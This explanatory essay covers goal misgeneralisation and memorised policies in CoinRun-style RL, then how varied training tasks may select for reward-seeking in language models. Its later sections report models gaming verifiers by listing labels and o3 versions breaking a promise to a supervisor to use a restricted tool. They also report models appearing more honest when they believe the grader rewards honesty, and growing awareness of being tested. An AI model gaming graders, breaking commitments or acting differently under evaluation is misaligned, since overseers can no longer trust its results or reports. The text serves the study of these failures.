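Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. If an attempt took about 100 steps, the agents played each level only about 20 times. They learned to reach the end competently. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end.

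An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often, so a raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, trained an agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps. Its agent collected the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may come from its agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent did not seek out the coin.

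Both other studies used an invisible coin as a control. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. The coin therefore had at most a small influence on where these agents went.

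The failure largely disappeared when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly on 2% of the training levels, and doing so on more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect it wherever it was.

It is harder to establish which proxy goal the agents had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to see whether an agent would stop there. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic predicted the highest value just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 images, the coin's presence made no clear difference to the critic's predictions. The critic's estimates therefore fitted a goal of reaching the wall, even though the actor's behaviour fitted one of moving right.

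### Four differences

| | Speedrun-like policy | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Higher than for a level-general policy, if time matters | The same for the proxy goal as for the intended goal |
| Where the agent fails | New levels from the same generator | Levels that differ in kind from the training levels |
| Competence when it fails | Usually reduced | Retained |
| Effect of more levels of the same kind | The failure shrinks | The failure can remain |

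The difference in training reward is clearest in the two-route example, where the agent that has memorised its levels gets a training reward of 6.45 and the cautious agent gets 5.47, so training favours the memorised route. By contrast, when every coin is at the end, an agent heading for the coin and one heading for the end can make the same moves, so reward cannot favour either. Lemma 3 also allows ties, so a speedrun-like policy does not always have an advantage.

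The two failures also need different tests. Testing on levels from a new seed is enough to expose a memorised route, because the hazards are in different places. The coin is still at the end of those levels, so exposing an agent that has learned to reach the end instead of the coin requires changing a feature that the generator kept constant, in this case the coin's position.

Competence is a matter of degree. Bertran and colleagues' least protected agent still collected the coin on about 75% of new levels, so it had kept much of its general skill. An agent with a proxy goal can also die on a difficult level but, unlike an agent that has memorised its training levels, it continues to make mistakes even when it plays well.

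The effect of adding levels is the strongest reason to treat the two failures as distinct. Cobbe and colleagues found almost no gap between performance on training and new CoinRun levels with 16,000 training levels and their deeper network. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels, and Shah and colleagues used about 100 million, but their agents still ran past the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2,000 of their levels, those levels did far more to prevent this than the other 98,000.

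A little variation of the right kind is not always enough to prevent the failure, though. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

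### A test that separates them

An experimenter can distinguish the two failures by changing the level and the coin's position separately. The table lists the behaviour to expect under each kind of policy if the agent follows it well.

| Test levels | Memorised routes | Goal of reaching the end | Goal of reaching the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels, unchanged | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
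| New levels, coin at the end | Often dies or gets stuck | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| New levels, coin moved | Often dies or gets stuck | Reaches the end, often without the coin | Gets the coin |
| Training levels, coin moved | Reaches the end, often without the coin | Reaches the end, often without the coin | Gets the coin |

The experimenter should record deaths, arrivals at the end and coins separately, because a single score would not distinguish these outcomes. Making the coin invisible would again show how often the agent collects it by accident.

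If the coin is moved on a training level, an agent that has memorised a route and an agent whose goal is to reach the end will both run past it. New levels are therefore needed to tell the two apart.

Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition in a 20-by-20 grid. Instead of training agents, they wrote rules to generate four kinds of path. One kind imitated an agent that had memorised a single route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. This agent started in a random place and moved at random until it reached the memorised route, which it then followed. Another kind imitated an agent that always took the shortest path to the goal's old position.

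The calculation gave the memorised route a probability of about 7% of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was over 99.9% for the path to the old position, the same as for a path to the correct goal. The definition therefore works on these paths, but the memorising agent was an easy case because it moved at random whenever it was off its route. A speedrun-like CoinRun agent may keep running and jumping to the right until it dies, which could look purposeful. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

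### Where the two overlap

If an agent trains on only one level, it is hard to tell whether it has memorised a route or learned the goal of reaching a place. Moving the starting position can help, since an agent that knows only one sequence of moves will get lost. But an agent may memorise what to do from many positions, as Zhang and colleagues' maze agents did, and still score highly from random starting positions. Until such an agent plays a new level, whether it has a large set of memorised reactions or a goal tied to that level is partly a matter of description.

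Time pressure can also offset the training reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal. This argument rests on the discount formula, and none of the experiments in this section tests it. Suppose the coin is usually at the end of the level, and checking whether it is somewhere else takes five extra steps. An agent that never checks reaches the end sooner but misses every coin that has moved. The break-even rule for the blind jump applies here too, so not checking earns more if the share of levels with a moved coin is below 1 − γ⁵. With γ at 0.99, the limit is about 4.9%, so the proxy goal would earn more even if 2% of the levels had a moved coin. With γ at 0.999, as in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the limit is only 0.5%, so checking would earn more at 2%. In CoinRun the agent can often see the coin as it passes, so checking probably takes fewer than five steps.

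An agent that doesn't check where the coin is takes the same kind of shortcut as one that jumps without looking, but it doesn't need to recognise the level to benefit. If the coin is at the end of every level the generator can produce, going straight there is the best policy that doesn't depend on memorising levels, and it becomes a mistake only when the coin is placed elsewhere.

Time pressure can also discourage a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues built a game that rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents often collected all the keys before opening the last chests. These detours lowered their discounted reward, so training on such levels would have discouraged collecting unneeded keys.

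### Training against the worst levels

If the proxy goal fails only on rare levels, those levels may affect average reward too little to change what an agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how to make such levels have more influence on training. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one.

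Standard training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal make up a share α of the mix, an agent that always pursues the proxy goal scores at most α below the best possible average. When α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can produce this agent, even though pursuing the intended goal would earn slightly more reward.

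The alternative uses *regret*, the shortfall from the best policy for a particular level:

regret(π, level) = highest value of any policy on the level − value of π on the level

*Minimax regret* training is meant to make the policy's largest regret as small as possible. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret on levels with moved coins, so it gets more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible value on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, that the adversary can find the worst levels, and that the reward is correct on them.

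They tested the idea in three small maze games, mixing ordinary and distinguishing levels in different proportions:

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
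| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

The shares ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training generated new levels throughout, so agents had no small fixed set to memorise. Below the shares in the last column, agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with two approximations of minimax regret. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also slightly edits stored levels to create similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods led to the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas standard training needed 10%.

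The results depended heavily on how well the method estimated regret. With an exact calculation of the best possible return, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even at 0.001%. A practical version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, this version did worse than standard training because an agent with the wrong habit rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels, so its regret there looked small.

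No method can replay a distinguishing level it has never encountered. When the original mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, standard training eventually overcame the proxy goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, it achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

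Minimax regret would not remove memorised shortcuts if the adversary could choose only from a fixed set of levels. In the two-route example, the speedrun-like agent knows every level and so has no regret on any of them. The cautious agent has a regret of 1.22 on each clear level, because the jump would have been faster. Minimising the largest regret over that set therefore favours the speedrun-like agent, just as maximising average value does.

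When the agent cannot identify new levels, the method discourages always jumping, which has a regret of 5.47 on a hazardous level. But jumping at random 18.2% of the time gives the smallest possible maximum regret, about 1.00. If 20% of levels had hazards, this agent would die on about 3.6% of all levels and have a value of 5.45, slightly less than the cautious agent's 5.47. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that some regret is unavoidable when an agent cannot observe the whole level, and that their guarantee is then weaker.

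### How earlier training affects later goals

When several goals would earn the same reward, what the agent learned earlier can help determine which one it pursues. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in eight-by-eight mazes. Every attempt used a new maze, so memorised layouts cannot explain the results.

The agents earned reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second object for another 3 million. Brown and Young tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair. Their main analysis covers 108 agents. They trained another 190 with distracting objects in the maze to test their predictions.

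The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, as in chess ratings, and used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs they had left out of the calculation. Excluding near-ties, about 90% of the predictions were right. Training had never rewarded a choice between two such objects, so it had not directly required this consistency.

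Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. The agent often kept its preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature became stronger, and the agent learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until they add up to a fixed target. In the following example, the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn.

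| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After the first stage in the last row, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training in the second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, divided between "red" and "cross". The value of "diamond" stays the same because no diamond appears in that stage. The agent would then prefer a black diamond to a black cross, although its most recent training was on a cross.

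In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that considered only the last training stage and 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes were equally likely. A version that included both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153. What an agent had trained on therefore mattered considerably, but the order made only a small difference overall. Brown and Young used one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once, so the strength of particular features may not carry over to other systems.

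### One problem or two

Both failures can be described as cases where training doesn't constrain the policy enough. Several policies do well on the training levels and differ only in situations that training did not cover. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation in these terms. Which policy the agent learns depends on which ones are easy for its network to learn and on chance.

The epistemic POMDP can represent both kinds of uncertainty. The agent's training can be consistent with a world that has a hazard after the gap, and also with one where the coin is halfway along the level. A good policy would allow for either change. Some proposed remedies are also similar. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a human when the models disagree, which resembles using ensembles to detect unfamiliar levels.

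On this view, a speedrun-like policy relies on facts that are fixed within a level but vary between levels, such as whether a landing spot is clear, whereas an agent with a proxy goal relies on facts that are the same on every training level, such as the coin being at the end. Adding levels from the same generator varies the landing spots but still puts the coin at the end.

The main objection is that "too little constraint" describes speedrunning poorly, because training rewards the memorised route more than the careful one when time matters. A better search for the policy with the highest training reward would make this failure worse, but it would not settle a tie between two goals that earn equal training reward.

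Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that measures which normally improve generalisation may not affect goal misgeneralisation, or may make it more harmful. Its example is an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

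The objection is stronger in practice, because training on more varied levels can reduce memorisation but also create the conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralisation, since agents trained without enough variety tend to memorise action sequences that fail elsewhere. An agent trained on a few hundred CoinRun levels may die too early in a new level to show which goal it has learned. After training on 100,000 levels, it can reach the end of a new level without collecting the coin.

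## What more varied training tasks select for in language-model agents

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on reused tasks. The model attempts a coding or maths problem, and a *grader* scores the result to determine the reward. The grader is often a program that runs tests or compares the answer with a known one. Such training could reward memorised solutions, as training on a small set of game levels does. It could also reward a strategy that scores highly on every task but isn't what the developers wanted.

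### A coding task as a level

A typical coding task gives the model a copy of a software project, a description of a bug and a set of tests. The model opens files, edits them and runs commands, and earns a reward if the tests pass at the end. If the project and the tests never change, the same commands give the same results on every attempt, so the task is an instance in Bertran and colleagues' sense. It is also partially observable, because the model has to open a file to see what is in it.

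On a familiar coding task, a speedrun-like policy would edit the right line immediately, without reading the surrounding code or running the tests. This saves steps and does no harm there, but on a new task the policy would be editing without the information it needs to get the edit right. As in CoinRun, careful work loses reward on familiar tasks only if there is time pressure, such as a step limit or a penalty for long answers.

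A language model samples each word from a set of probabilities, so two attempts at a task are rarely identical. This randomness comes from the policy and doesn't change the task, but it makes exact replay unreliable. If a memorised solution has 500 words and the model reproduces each one with probability 0.99, it gets the whole text right less than 1% of the time. However, many different texts can pass the same tests, so the model may only need to remember the idea of the fix. A task is less like a fixed level when it includes a simulated user or when another language model does the grading, because the same actions can then have different results.

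Language models may also repeat each task far less often than game-playing agents do. *No Reset* (2026), a paper on training agents over sequences of tasks, describes a comparison run on 9,600 single tasks. The model made three passes through the set and attempted each task eight times per pass, or 24 times in total. That is close to the about 20 attempts per level in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, and far below the 5,000 in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment with 500 levels.

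The model in that run had even fewer chances to use what it had memorised. All eight attempts in a pass contribute to the same update, so anything the model learns about a task can help with that task only on later passes, and there are at most two of those. But a large pretrained model may need fewer repetitions to memorise something than a small network trained from random weights.

### Pretraining and memorised tasks

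A CoinRun agent learns about a level only by playing it, but a language model may have read a task, its solution or a discussion of both during pretraining. For example, models' training data has included some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents built from real bugs in public software projects, so a high score on those problems may partly reflect recall. But a model that read a fix during pretraining did not find it by trial and reward, so its score is not evidence that reinforcement learning favours memorising.

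Testing the model before and after reinforcement learning can help separate these causes. Suppose it solves 40% of the training tasks and 30% of similar new tasks before, and 70% and 50% after. The gap has grown from 10 points to 20. Memorising during reinforcement learning could explain the extra 10 points, although the model might also have improved faster on tasks it already partly knew.

Higher scores after reinforcement learning may not mean that the model learned something new. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can train a model to choose, for each problem, among strategies already present in its pretraining data. Choosing among these strategies sometimes contributed more than improving them. In other experiments, rewards unrelated to correctness raised some models' maths scores almost as much as accurate rewards did, while other model families barely improved.

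*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a failure that resembles memorising a level, in tasks where a model has to work out a logical rule from examples. After reinforcement learning, models stopped looking for rules and listed the label of each example instead. For example, instead of answering "red objects are positive", a model might answer that objects 2, 5 and 7 are positive. A grader that checks only the listed objects accepts this answer, even though it can't be used to label any other object.

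Each of these answers fits only one task, but the habit of listing labels works on every task with the same kind of grader, so adding more such tasks would probably strengthen the habit. A grader that also tested the model's rule on unseen examples would not reward it.

### Why variety favours general strategies

Training can reinforce a general strategy on every task where the strategy works, but it reinforces a trick that works on just one task only during training on that task. What the model learns on one task may also make it more likely to use the general strategy on others.

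As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose training consists of 10,000 updates, shared equally among the tasks. Each update strengthens a trick by one unit on the current task only, and strengthens a general strategy by one unit on the current task and 0.01 units on every other task.

| Number of tasks | Strength of each task's trick | Strength of the general strategy on each task |
|---|---|---|
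| 10 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 101 |

The trick and the general strategy are almost equally strong with ten tasks, but with 10,000 tasks the general strategy is about a hundred times stronger than the trick. Because the number of updates is fixed, both get less practice and are weaker than they were with ten tasks, but the trick loses far more practice.

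*Physics of RL*, an early 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. Its example of a general strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. A model can also earn high reward without thinking about reward, in the extreme case by memorising a table of good actions for every training task.

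In the toy model, the expected reward on a task is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking, s is the average reward when it does, and l is the average reward when it does not. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. Training changes all three numbers.

Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.3. Reward-seeking earns twice as much as the local skill, so training makes it more common. This happens slowly at first, because only one attempt in a hundred involves reward-seeking. The other 99 give the model practice in the local skill, and if l catches up with s early enough, reward-seeking remains rare.

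If n tasks are equally similar to one another, and a fraction c of each update carries over to every other task, learning is 1 + (n − 1)c times as fast as on a single task. In the post's example, reward-seeking carries over well and local skill hardly at all. Adding tasks therefore speeds up the growth of reward-seeking but barely affects local skill, so reward-seeking wins once there are enough tasks.

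The number of tasks required depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies that number by about the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks showed the same general pattern across different starting conditions and degrees of task similarity.

These results depend on assumptions that favour reward-seeking. They assume that it earns more than the local skill at the start, at least on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well. The model also leaves out any penalty for long reasoning, which could discourage thinking about the grader on every task. The post warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes experiments on simple language models where researchers can measure each quantity. Greater variety should also favour many abilities that developers want, because useful skills such as arithmetic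 carry over between tasks too.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal way to study these effects, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they checked it on several models and training methods. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

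### Testing whether a model tries to please its grader

A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Apollo Research and OpenAI designed to tell the two apart.

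They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the users prefer it

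A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents had to put the grader and the users in conflict, because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume users wanted the same thing. Other versions of the documents replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average across 14 coding tests. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

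Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look better behaved.

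To check the method, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. The average grader gap was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The gap changed much less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5.

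The o3 results show a change over one training run, but not that varied tasks caused it, because later versions had also had more training. Researchers could test the effect of variety by training separate copies of the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks with the same amount of computing power, then comparing their grader gaps.

A model can cheat on a task without being reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that spins in circles because this earns points, although its policy has no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model, on the other hand, might not cheat on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice. It would also behave well on new tasks, as long as it expected graders to notice cheating there too. Testing on new tasks exposes memorised routes, but it would not reveal why this model behaves well.

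The breadth of this behaviour is disputed. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, writes that current models tend to become reward-seekers. A narrower interpretation in the discussion of *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* is that o3 tries to solve the task at hand in certain coding situations but would probably not behave this way elsewhere. The tests with invented documents cannot settle this, because most of them also involved coding.

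### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses graders that can check answers automatically. The institute has published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after this stage, so vigji could compare them. The work was a project for a training course, and its code and test outputs are public.

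Olmo 3 and o3 differ in ways that might explain the result. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, developers trained two of the model's main variants partly on the outputs of other leading models. These variants could have picked up habits from those models before reinforcement learning began, which would make it less informative to compare them before and after that stage. The method can also miss an effect if the documents don't change what a model believes. Højmark and colleagues found that in some tests their models seldom recalled the new beliefs.

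A simpler explanation is that Olmo 3's training did not favour reward-seeking. This can happen in the toy model, where reward-seeking stays rare if it starts out too uncommon or if there are too few tasks.

Reinforcement learning does seem to have affected a related trait in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two versions trained on the same data, one with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The longer-trained version mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. New kinds of tasks cannot explain the increase, because the data were the same. This finding is compatible with vigji's result, because recognising a test is different from trying to please a grader.

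### What variety can and cannot fix

Adding training tasks is still good advice when the problem is memorisation, but it can strengthen an unwanted strategy if that strategy earns reward on all the new tasks.

In CoinRun, researchers could discourage agents from always running to the end of the level by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues argue that varying the tasks in this way may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns high reward on every task. If it predicts wrongly, it loses reward, but this may only teach it to predict the grader better.

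Better graders can still help, because they bring what earns reward closer to what developers want. Developers can also use *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions openly allow behaviour that would otherwise count as cheating, so a model that uses a shortcut is following its instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this can help well-intentioned models compete with reward-seekers during training. It also argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training can favour.

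Developers can also make use of the fact that general strategies tend to spread to other tasks. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations and found improvements well beyond the training tasks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including better behaviour in kinds of situation left out of training. Their results with other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.
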